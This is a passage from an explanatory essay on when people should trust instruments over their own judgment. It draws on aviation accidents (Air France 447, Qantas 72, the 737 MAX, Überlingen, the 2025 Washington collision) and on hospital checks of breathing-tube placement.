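Redundancy is how designers reach such small numbers. Suppose an aircraft has three sensors, each wrong on one flight in 1,000, and their failures are independent. If p is the probability that one sensor is wrong, the probability that at least two are wrong on the same flight is

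3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 0.001, this comes to about 3 in a million, so a single sensor is more than 300 times as likely to fail as the three-sensor system.

If ice blocks all three sensors on one flight in 10,000, it adds 100 failures per million flights to the original 3, so the total is over thirty times the calculated rate. Even if only one in a hundred of each sensor's failures comes from a cause that affects all three, the total is about 13 per million flights. Adding sensors of the same kind hardly helps. With five, the chance that a majority fail independently is only about 1 in 100 million, but the shared cause still produces 10 failures per million flights.

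A common-cause failure can also defeat the voting. Independent faults rarely produce the same wrong number, so a computer can usually detect them. But ice pushes every probe's reading in the same direction, so the wrong readings may agree. BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s and similar A340s had lost reliable speed readings in cruise. In two of them, an autopilot came back into use while two wrong speed readings agreed.

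### Air France 447

Early on 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, in cloud over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

Ice crystals bounce off the outside of a cold probe, so no visible ice builds up there. They collect inside the tube when they enter faster than the heater can melt them, and the pressure in the tube falls. The left-hand speed display dropped from about 275 knots to 60 and stayed wrong for 29 seconds, and the standby display was wrong for somewhat longer. The fault also affected the altitude readings, because the A330 uses measured speed to correct them. One display showed a drop of about 330 feet that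 had not happened.

Both pilots soon realised that they had lost their airspeed readings, but their attitude and thrust displays still worked. Within ten seconds, the pilot flying had raised the nose from its cruise position of about 2.5 degrees above the horizon to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. His colleague compared the altitude displays, saw that the aircraft was climbing and asked him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. In a BEA simulation without his inputs, the aircraft slowly rolled to the left but hardly changed its pitch or height.

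BEA could not establish why he kept pulling back. Surprise and a false reading of lost altitude may explain the first pull. The *flight director*, a pair of crossbars that show the pilot where to steer, may have made things worse. The crossbars vanished when the airspeed readings disagreed and reappeared whenever two readings agreed. When they reappeared, their target had changed from holding altitude to climbing, first at 6,000 feet per minute and later at 1,400. When the stall warning sounded continuously, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the crossbars were directing him to raise the nose slightly. BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow them. If so, he made a commission error, because the warning and the attitude display were both evidence against following them.

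He also felt the aircraft begin to shake as the wing approached the stall. The shaking was evidence of a stall, but BEA suggests that he took it for a sign of flying too fast, a danger that pilots' theory courses had stressed. Almost a minute into the warning, he said he had the impression that they "have speed", and he cut the thrust.

The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The system was designed to treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work and might otherwise cause false alarms. In the deep stall, the speeds fell below that limit. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then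 pulled back and the warning stopped. The absence of a warning was evidence of safety only when the measured speeds were high enough for the system to use the readings.

Almost all the crews who heard the same stall warning in earlier incidents found it surprising and irrelevant, partly because turbulence could set it off briefly at cruising altitude. But it could help a crew that acted on it. When the probes of a TAM A330 iced up in 2003, both pilots pulled the nose up sharply. This set off stall warnings, and they responded with strong nose-down inputs. Their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

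The probes had passed every inspection because they worked before the ice formed and would have worked after it cleared. The gap was in certification, where regulations required probes to be tested against supercooled water, at altitudes up to 30,000 feet and temperatures down to −40 °C. Airbus had added tests with ice crystals, but these assumed a crystal size of 1 millimetre, and no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft might meet.

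A second gap concerned the pilots. Airbus rated a sudden loss of speed readings as "major" because crews had a procedure and training for it. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines reported 16 incidents that each pointed to at least two blocked probes. Nine of these incidents were in 2008. Airbus concluded each time that the systems had worked as designed. On 30 March 2009 the European regulator, EASA, kept the rating and decided not to make new probes compulsory. Experience gave this decision some support, since all 13 flights that BEA later studied had stayed within safe limits. But the recordings and pilots' accounts did not show any of the 13 crews using the procedure on which the rating depended.

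### Flying without a speed reading

The procedure for unreliable airspeed replaces the speed reading with a known combination of pitch and engine power. In level flight, lift has to equal weight, which BEA writes in a form equivalent to

mg = K × P × C × M²

Here m is the aircraft's mass, g is gravity, P is the outside air pressure, M is the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound and K is a constant for the aircraft. C measures how much lift the wing produces at a given angle of attack. At a fixed weight and altitude, C × M² must stay constant, so each speed requires its own angle of attack. In level flight, the nose points above the horizon by about that angle. Each speed also requires a certain thrust to balance the drag. A pilot who sets the right pitch and thrust will therefore get the right speed, even if the speed display is wrong.

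Crews memorize the first steps for handling unreliable airspeed readings. They turn off the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust, which may all be using those readings, and set a rough pitch and thrust. For an A330 at cruising altitude, this means 5 degrees nose-up with climb power. Once the aircraft is stable, they look up more exact values for level flight in a table, and only then try to work out which speed source has failed.

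Pilots need to watch pitch closely at altitude. In cruise, one extra degree of angle of attack corresponds to a loss of about 25 knots, compared with 5 knots during take-off or approach. The A330's stall warning begins only about 1.5 degrees above the normal cruising angle. The Air France pilot raised the nose by 8 or 9 degrees, far more than the procedure would have allowed.

The pilot following this procedure still ignores bodily feelings of tilt but now has reason to think the speed display is unreliable, and so turns to the artificial horizon and engine gauges, which don't depend on the Pitot probes. Other comparisons can also expose the fault. In an example from BEA, an A330 flies at an airspeed of 461 knots into a 30-knot headwind, so its ground speed is 431 knots. If ice reduces the calculated airspeed to 182 knots while the ground speed stays the same, the computer calculates a tailwind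 of 249 knots. A pilot who saw the wind reading change that much would have good reason to suspect the probe.

Getting crews to start the procedure is harder. All three Air France pilots had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months, but in a low-altitude scenario without the stream of messages they faced over the Atlantic. The A330's message screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, without identifying faulty speed readings as the cause. The procedure's name also caused confusion. Some crews in earlier incidents were sure their speed readings were wrong, so they did not think instructions for "unreliable" airspeed applied to them.

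### Qantas 72

Eight months before the Air France accident, an accident involving another A330 showed that two good sensors out of three may not be enough. *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), covers a Qantas flight from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. At 37,000 feet, one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. The unit was probably labelling one measurement as another, so the flight control computers could receive some other value as an angle of attack.

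Two minutes later the computers pushed the nose down, as though to prevent a stall. FlightGlobal reported that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling. The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder plunge came almost three minutes after the first.

The other two units were working correctly throughout. For angle of attack, however, the computers averaged the readings from two of the units, rather than taking the middle value of all three, and used the third to help detect errors. When a reading jumped, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single spike, but if another arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as genuine.

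The pilots could tell that something was badly wrong. The captain's speed and altitude readings fluctuated, and the crew heard warnings for both a stall and excessive speed, which could hardly both be true. The copilot's display and the standby instruments stayed steady, so the crew could compare the captain's readings against them. Everyone on board also felt the aircraft drop. Their senses and the working instruments were right, and the flight control computers were wrong. However, the pilots never had a chance to decide which to trust, because the computers moved the control surfaces themselves.

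Such a failure is very hard to find by waiting for it to happen in service. The ATSB judged the filtering to be generally very effective, and knew of no other case of this flaw pushing the nose down in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. That is a rate of about 4 in 100 million per hour, which would be acceptable for a hazardous failure but not for a catastrophic one, though the true rate can't be estimated reliably from a single event. The spikes were known to have occurred only three times in 128 million hours of use. Validation had missed the combination of repeated spikes and an interval between them that let them past the filter, but a designer who set out to defeat the filter could have found it in a laboratory.

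### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one at a time. MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the measured angle of attack was too high. If the sensor it was using failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again each time the pilots corrected it.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), traced the loss of control to a faulty sensor feeding MCAS. A repair shop had left the sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. A test after installation should have revealed the error, but investigators found no good evidence that mechanics had done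 it properly.

The pilots could compare two sets of instruments. The speeds and altitudes on the captain's side differed from the copilot's, and the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall while the copilot's did not. It was daylight, so they could also see outside. They felt the nose becoming heavier, and the captain used the trim switches to raise it more than 20 times. But they did not know about MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual. The alert that should have warned them when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on this aircraft, because Boeing's software had linked it to an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

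On the aircraft's previous flight, the day before, the crew handled the same fault by switching off the electric trim, which disabled MCAS, and flew on to Jakarta. Their entry in the maintenance log was incomplete, and mechanics did not fix the problem. The next crew had no way of learning what the previous crew had done.

As with the Airbus speed probes, Boeing's safety case depended on what pilots would do. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the company followed US guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, and did not examine repeated false activations. The investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots were wrong and did not fit the rating. The rating was critical because a system whose failure is rated major can be allowed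 to rely on a single sensor. If Boeing had rated repeated activation as catastrophic, the ban on single faults that cause catastrophic failures would have ruled out the design.

Boeing and the FAA then told airlines about MCAS and how to counteract it, but regulators did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed a few minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had failed just after take-off. The crew switched off the electric trim, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

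Investigators still disagree about parts of this accident. Ethiopia's bureau blamed the bad readings on an electrical fault, but the US accident investigator, the NTSB, concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The NTSB also argued that the crew could have recovered by using existing procedures, which included managing the aircraft's speed. It may be right, but two crews, one of which had received instructions, had failed to contain the problem while facing several alerts at once. The procedures were therefore a weak reason for giving a single sensor so much control. Bird strikes and electrical faults are both ordinary hazards, and comparing the two sensors would have revealed the bad readings in either case.

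### Changes since the accidents

Within months of the Air France crash, EASA ordered airlines to replace the model of speed probe involved on their A330s, and to fit probes from a different manufacturer in at least two of the three positions. Using probes from two manufacturers gives some protection against a weakness in one design, though ice can still affect both. Rules that the FAA adopted in 2014 and EASA in 2015 now require speed probes on new airliner designs to work in ice crystals as well as supercooled water.

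Pilots now get more of the training that the Air France crew lacked. Since March 2019, the FAA has required US airline pilots to practise in a simulator both flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall. But pilots usually know the exercise is coming, as they do in disorientation lessons.

Airbus rewrote the angle-of-attack logic after the Qantas accident, and the maker of the air data unit improved its ability to detect faulty transmissions.

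The 737 MAX needed more extensive changes before the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. The disagreement alert works on every aircraft, and pilots must train for MCAS failures in a simulator. Two sensors are enough for MCAS because the aircraft can fly safely without it, so the computer doesn't need to identify which sensor is right. A stall warning is harder to do without, so a US law of December 2022 requires Boeing to add a further, calculated source of angle of attack to the MAX and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. The deadlines run from the certification of the largest version, the MAX 10.

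In August 2024 the FAA also revised its general safety rule for new airliner designs. The rule now explicitly requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must also eliminate significant faults that could stay hidden until a second failure made them dangerous or, where that is impractical, limit how long they can stay hidden. The undetected failure of a backup sensor is one such fault, since the aircraft may fly for months with less redundancy than its crew believes.

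## Collision warnings that outrank pilots' eyes and controllers

When two aircraft are about to collide, their crews may have only half a minute to get out of each other's way, less time than pilots can often take to check a doubtful airspeed reading against other instruments. The onboard Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) then issues an instruction such as "climb". International rules require pilots to obey it, even if a controller has just told them to descend or they think they can see that the other aircraft will miss.

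Regulators adopted TCAS because controllers, and pilots watching for other aircraft, had failed to prevent collisions. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes the 1986 collision of an airliner and a light aircraft near Cerritos, California, which killed 82 people. In January 1989 the FAA ordered large airliners to carry the system.

### How TCAS works

Aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to signals from ground radar and can report the aircraft's altitude. TCAS sends similar signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft. From the replies, it works out each aircraft's distance, altitude and approximate direction. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study of a collision in 2002, explains that the computer then estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, known as tau. For aircraft heading straight at each other,

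tau = distance / closing speed

Two jets approaching head-on, each at 450 knots, get a nautical mile closer every 4 seconds, so at 12 miles apart they have 48 seconds left. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a *traffic advisory* at about this point, with a voice repeating "traffic". Pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet, because the display is too imprecise to steer by and the other crew might move the same way.

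At 35 seconds, or just under 9 miles in this example, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory* if the aircraft are also going to pass too close in height. This is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, never to turn. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio. The first to select a direction sends a message that rules out the same direction for the other, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If both select the same direction at once, the unit with the higher transponder address switches to the opposite direction. TCAS keeps recalculating and can order a faster climb or a reversal.

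The designers assumed that pilots would start to respond within 5 seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Reaching that rate takes another 3 seconds at the standard acceleration of a quarter of gravity. A pilot who starts from level flight and responds this way climbs or descends about 700 feet within 35 seconds of the warning. If two aircraft start at the same height and one crew responds as assumed, the vertical distance between them depends on what the other crew does.

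| What the other crew does | Height difference after 35 seconds |
|---|---|
| Follows its advisory promptly | about 1,400 feet |
| Follows it ten seconds late | about 1,200 feet |
| Stays level | about 700 feet |
| Moves the opposite way, just as promptly | none |

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft heading north from Bergamo were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both while also guiding a late Airbus towards another airport on a second screen ten feet away. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone line and the visual part of his conflict warning system. A German controller received a conflict warning and tried three times to call him, but could not get through.

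The FAA gives the official timeline, shown here in seconds before the collision.

| Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
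| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, while the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 5 | A copilot in the Tupolev says, "It says 'climb'" |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

When the first "climb" warning sounded, the copilot objected and was told that the controller was guiding them down. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was approaching from the left. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

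Neither crew broke its own company's procedures. The Tupolev's operations manual described following controllers' instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator based its manual on FAA guidance, which clearly required pilots to follow a resolution advisory. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that controllers had priority, but it also stressed following TCAS when a controller's instruction conflicted with it. Germany's accident investigators listed these contradictions among the systemic causes.

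### When the right move depends on the other crew

The formula for two sources that disagree assumes that the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone else does, but the right direction for the Tupolev depended on what the Boeing did. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the controller's instruction to descend would have worked, because the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below that altitude by the time their paths crossed. Descending was fatal because the Boeing's crew was obeying TCAS and descending too.

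Pilots therefore have a reason to obey TCAS even if their own judgment is just as good. A crew that follows its advisory can expect the other aircraft to go the other way, provided the other crew follows its advisory too. Similarly, neither side of the road is inherently safer to drive on, but a driver who picks one independently is dangerous.

TCAS should outrank the controller largely because time is short. A controller could also send one aircraft up and the other down, but would have to notice the problem and then speak to the crews one after the other, on a channel that other aircraft are using. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) cites a study of expert tower controllers whose average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. Two TCAS units can exchange their choices almost immediately.

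The German investigators added that a resolution advisory deserves priority because TCAS issues one only when other safeguards, such as the controller, have failed or are not working well enough. If so, a controller's excellent average record would be the wrong figure to use, since it comes mostly from flights without an advisory. The argument is only partly right. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, found that 65 per cent of the first advisories they examined in European airspace were instructions to level off, which typically arise when controllers have separated the aircraft correctly.

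Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 36,000 feet and another is climbing to 35,000 feet at 2,100 feet per minute. As the second passes 34,800 feet, it is 1,200 feet below the first and would reach the same height in 34 seconds if it kept climbing. TCAS has no information about the controller's instruction to stop at 35,000 feet, so it may order the crew to level off. The controller was right in this case, but obeying TCAS only means that the crew stops climbing slightly early.

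### The rule after Überlingen

A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told the wrong Japan Airlines aircraft to descend. Its crew followed that instruction instead of a TCAS instruction to climb, while the crew of the other aircraft obeyed TCAS and descended. The captain of the first aircraft saw the other one and dived under it at the last moment, injuring about 100 people on board. He avoided the collision by sight, but he had to do so only because his crew had not followed TCAS.

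In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, stated explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. This second rule spares the crew a competing instruction like the one the Tupolev's crew argued about.

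### Why seeing the other aircraft is not enough

ICAO's guidance warns that the aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one that caused the advisory. Several aircraft may be in view in busy airspace, and at night the pilot can see only their lights.

Pilots also find it hard to judge another aircraft's height. At a distance of 5 nautical miles, an aircraft 500 feet higher appears only about one degree above eye level. The horizon is a poor guide to eye level, because from 36,000 feet it lies about 3 degrees lower. An aircraft at the pilot's own height therefore appears well above the horizon, and a pilot who mistook the horizon for eye level would judge that aircraft to be about 1,600 feet too high at 5 nautical miles.

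Even a pilot who has found the right aircraft and judged its height correctly can't see what its crew is about to do. If that crew has just received an instruction to descend, descending to pass underneath them may look sensible but leads towards a collision.

The FAA has been less strict than ICAO about this. Its 2011 guidance for airlines excused pilots from following an advisory if they had definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and could stay clear by sight. The exception is reasonable when the pilot has identified the right aircraft, but a pilot who has picked out the wrong one may feel just as certain.

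### Exceptions and false advisories

Pilots may depart from a TCAS advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, of wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) or of the ground ahead take priority over TCAS. These exceptions concern dangers that TCAS isn't designed to detect, since it measures where other aircraft are and not whether the wing is about to stall. They don't require the pilot to judge the other aircraft better than TCAS does.

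TCAS can also warn of aircraft that do not exist. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received such warnings, some calling for evasive action. Senator Ted Cruz told a Senate hearing that the US Navy and Secret Service had been testing anti-drone equipment on radio frequencies close to those TCAS uses.

Seeing an empty sky does little to help a pilot recognize such an error, because the pilot may have failed to spot the other aircraft. A report that several other crews nearby have had phantom warnings would be an undercutting defeater, but it may not arrive within 35 seconds. The controller can't always provide a cross-check either. Controllers' screens show the altitude that each transponder reports, so a transponder that sends the wrong altitude can cause the same error on the controller's screen and in TCAS. This is a common-cause failure like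 those among aircraft speed probes.

### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski studied pilots' compliance with resolution advisories for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, using 12 months of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours. Transponders reported 1,256 initial advisories to the ground. The researchers examined the 1,176 that lasted at least 8 seconds and could assess the responses to all but 144.

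They first applied strict industry guidelines. A pilot had "followed" an advisory if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed 8 seconds later. A response was "too weak" if it fell short, "opposite" if the aircraft was still moving in the wrong vertical direction, and "excessive" if it went beyond the required speed. By these definitions, pilots followed only 38 per cent of advisories.

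This test is harsh. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted 5 seconds to react, and then accelerates as expected, needs slightly more than 8 seconds to reach the required speed. A pilot who is climbing fast when told to level off may still be climbing after 8 seconds, and the test counts this as "opposite" even if the climb is slowing. The researchers therefore added a second method, based on whether the aircraft had changed its vertical speed as much as it reasonably could have.

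| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Allowing for reaction time and acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No measurable response | not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The second column is the better guide to what pilots were trying to do. Almost none moved against the advisory, but nearly a third responded too weakly. Pilots did worst on instructions to climb or descend, which demand the most. Even by the more lenient method, they followed only 85 of these 270 instructions, or 31 per cent, and 63 produced no measurable response. More time hardly helped, as pilots were following 26 per cent of the climb and descend advisories still active after 12 seconds.

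The radar data updated only every 4 seconds, and the estimates of vertical speed could be inaccurate. The study allowed for some error in vertical speed, but it couldn't show why pilots responded as they did. It also provides little evidence about the consequences of following or opposing an advisory. In close encounters with a "descend" advisory, aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically in the four cases where pilots followed it and 60 feet apart in the two where they did the opposite.

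EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, conducted with the airline association IATA. The pilots had not followed 15 per cent of advisories. The main reason, given in 45 per cent of those cases, was that they had seen the other aircraft. This rate of non-compliance is much lower than the radar study's, but the difference is smaller than it appears. A pilot who responded weakly would probably still report having followed the advisory, and by the more lenient radar method only about 10 per cent of responses were absent or opposite.

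Sight probably doesn't explain all the poor responses. Pilots are less likely to spot other traffic at high altitude, where aircraft close on each other faster. Yet above 29,000 feet, by the strict method, pilots followed only 11 of 68 instructions to climb or descend. Surprise and lack of practice may be part of the reason. In *What's Going On Up There?*, an article on the first edition of the radar study, Drozdowski and Michalski (2021) calculated that an advisory occurred about once every 6,600 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

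Some crews would have received no resolution advisory. In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 on which TCAS was apparently set to give traffic advisories only, even while cruising. The crew may not notice, because the display still shows the surrounding aircraft. On another 1,715 flights, TCAS was not working, switched off or not installed.

### Training the pilot or automating the manoeuvre

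EUROCONTROL recommends that pilots train regularly in simulators, in realistic scenarios and without being told that an advisory is coming. Pilots in a simulator still expect something to go wrong, as they do in disorientation training.

Since 2009, starting with the A380, Airbus has offered an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre while the pilots watch, ready to disconnect it. Removing a 5-second delay adds about 125 feet of separation for each aircraft that responds. The autopilot should also respond strongly enough, which would correct the most common fault in the radar data. The Eurocontrol study didn't compare aircraft with and without this mode, so these benefits are only calculated estimates.

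Having pilots fly TCAS manoeuvres by hand gives little protection against false advisories and delays the response to true ones. Pilots who obey the rule would fly most false advisories anyway, since they usually can't tell that an advisory is false in the time available. A computer will carry out a false advisory as readily as a true one, but a TCAS manoeuvre is much gentler than the plunge that false data caused on Qantas flight 72. A descent that begins with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity leaves passengers feeling three-quarters of their normal weight.

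Pilots can still help by recognising the exceptions, and they only need to be able to disconnect the autopilot to do this. Automation seems the better choice for resolution advisories on aircraft that can have it. Pilots would still need training for aircraft without the automatic mode, and to know when TCAS gives no instructions.

### Washington, January 2025

At 8.48 pm on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter's pilots had taken responsibility for avoiding the jet by sight, and TCAS could not issue a resolution advisory because the jet was too low.

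Near the airport, controllers would normally have had to keep the two aircraft 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Under *visual separation*, a pilot who reports seeing the other aircraft can take over the job of avoiding it, and no minimum distance then applies. Controllers at Reagan National relied on this to keep traffic moving.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about a jet "circling" to runway 33, meaning it would turn away from the line of aircraft approaching the main runway. Radio interference cut out the word "circling". The jet was 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aeroplanes approaching in the dark. The instructor pilot reported the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation. The NTSB concluded he had not positively identified the jet.

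Twenty seconds before the collision, a conflict alert was sounding in the tower. The controller asked again whether the helicopter had the jet in sight, then told it to pass behind. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of that instruction. The instructor pilot again reported an aircraft in sight.

One mistaken sighting weakened several safeguards. NTSB chair Homendy explains that the controller expected the helicopter to stay clear because its crew had said it would. The jet's pilots could hear the controller's side of the conversation but not the helicopter's. Investigators couldn't establish whether the pilots were listening, but if they were, they may have been reassured that the helicopter had seen them.

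The jet's crew first reacted to the helicopter about one second before impact. City lights had surrounded the helicopter until about 10 seconds before impact, and it hardly moved across the crew's view. Two aircraft flying steadily on a collision course keep the same bearing from each other, so each pilot sees the other aircraft as a light that stays still. People notice movement more easily, so an aircraft on a collision course can be the hardest to spot.

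TCAS detected the helicopter, and the jet's crew received a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, when they were about 450 feet above the ground. But the system issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent, and the airline trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. Many of the airline's pilots whom the NTSB interviewed didn't know the height at which resolution advisories stop. A pilot who doesn't know it could take the absence of an instruction as a sign that the conflict isn't serious, even though the system gives no instruction below that height however serious the conflict is. The Air France crew faced a similar problem when their stall warning stopped at very low measured speeds.

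Designers set the limit because early versions of TCAS issued false resolution advisories to landing aircraft about others waiting on the ground. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit. The NTSB simulated the accident with a newer system, ACAS Xa, modified to work at lower heights. In the simulation, the jet's crew received an instruction to manoeuvre, and the risk of collision fell by more than 90 per cent. The helicopter had no built-in collision warning system. Its pilots carried tablets that could have given an alert 48 seconds before impact, but their helmets couldn't receive the sound.

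The NTSB put much of the blame on the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach and relying too heavily on visual separation. A later US Army report also identified many systemic breakdowns, according to ABC News' *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (2026). The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether resolution advisories could work safely at lower heights and, if so, to require the change on existing aircraft. When it made that recommendation in January 2026, no aircraft in regular service was yet flying with ACAS Xa.

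## Two hospital monitors: exhaled carbon dioxide and blood oxygen

Hospitals have a rule much like the one requiring pilots to obey TCAS. If a monitor shows no carbon dioxide coming back through a breathing tube, the doctor should normally remove the tube, even after seeing it go into the windpipe. Good evidence supports this rule, because doctors' eyes and ears are much worse than the monitor at detecting a misplaced tube. The pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen, has weaker evidence behind it for some patients than for others, though its reading looks equally precise for everyone.

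### Why a misplaced tube kills

Before many operations, an anaesthetist gives drugs that make the patient unconscious and paralyse the muscles, including the breathing muscles. The anaesthetist then passes a tube through the mouth, between the vocal cords and into the windpipe, and a machine pushes oxygen through it into the lungs. The gullet, or oesophagus, opens just behind the windpipe, and if the tube goes there instead, the machine inflates the stomach and the lungs get no oxygen. Unless somebody notices, the patient will suffer brain damage and die within minutes.

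Tubes go into the gullet fairly often. *Time to retire 'No trace wrong place'* (Cook, 2025) reports that in randomised trials this happened in about 3 per cent of cases when doctors looked directly down the throat, and about 1 per cent when they used a *videolaryngoscope*, which has a camera on its blade. *Preventing unrecognised oesophageal intubation*, a 2022 international guideline by Chrimes, Higgs and colleagues, cites a rate of 1 in 18 in an international study of critically ill patients. Doctors usually notice the mistake and try again.

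A drop in blood oxygen is a late sign that the oxygen supply has stopped. Patients usually breathe pure oxygen for a few minutes before doctors insert a breathing tube, which can leave about two litres of it in the lungs. A resting adult uses roughly a quarter of a litre a minute, so a pulse oximeter may show normal readings for several minutes after the supply has stopped. Chrimes and colleagues warn doctors not to let a normal oxygen reading influence them when exhaled carbon dioxide is missing.

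A *capnograph* can reveal the error within a few breaths. The body produces carbon dioxide, which the blood carries to the lungs. It makes up about 5 per cent of the gas at the end of a normal breath out, compared with about 0.04 per cent of fresh air. The capnograph shines infrared light through gas from the breathing tube and measures how much of the light the carbon dioxide absorbs. Its screen plots the carbon dioxide level as a wave that rises when the patient breathes out and falls when fresh gas goes in. The stomach produces hardly any carbon dioxide, so a tube in the gullet usually gives a flat line.

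### Misting, chest rise and breath sounds

Doctors traditionally checked the position of a breathing tube by looking for mist inside it, watching for the chest to rise and listening to the lungs with a stethoscope. All three signs can appear even when the tube is in the gullet. Gas from the stomach is warm and damp enough to mist the plastic, and the sound of gas entering the stomach can carry to the chest.

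*Clinical tests for confirming tracheal intubation or excluding oesophageal intubation* (Hansel, Law and colleagues, 2023) pooled the studies that measured how often each sign is falsely reassuring. It also covered the oesophageal detector device, a rubber bulb or syringe that draws air from the breathing tube. Air flows into the device if the tube is in the windpipe, which has stiff walls, but the soft gullet collapses and blocks the flow.

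| Sign that the tube is in the windpipe | How often it appears when the tube is in the gullet | 95% confidence interval | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misting | 69% | 43–87% | 115 |
| Breath sounds over the lungs | 14% | 8–23% | 217 |
| Breath sounds over the lungs and none over the stomach | 18% | 8–36% | 506 |
| Air returns to the detector device | 5% | 2–9% | 3,024 |

Hansel and colleagues found only one study of chest rise, and its subjects were not human. Cook says that in practice the chest often rises when the tube is in the gullet.

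Suppose that 3 per cent of tubes go into the gullet and that nearly all correctly placed tubes mist. Out of 1,000 tubes, 30 are in the gullet and about 21 of those mist, along with nearly all of the 970 in the windpipe. The chance that a misted tube is in the gullet is therefore

21 / (21 + 970) ≈ 2 per cent

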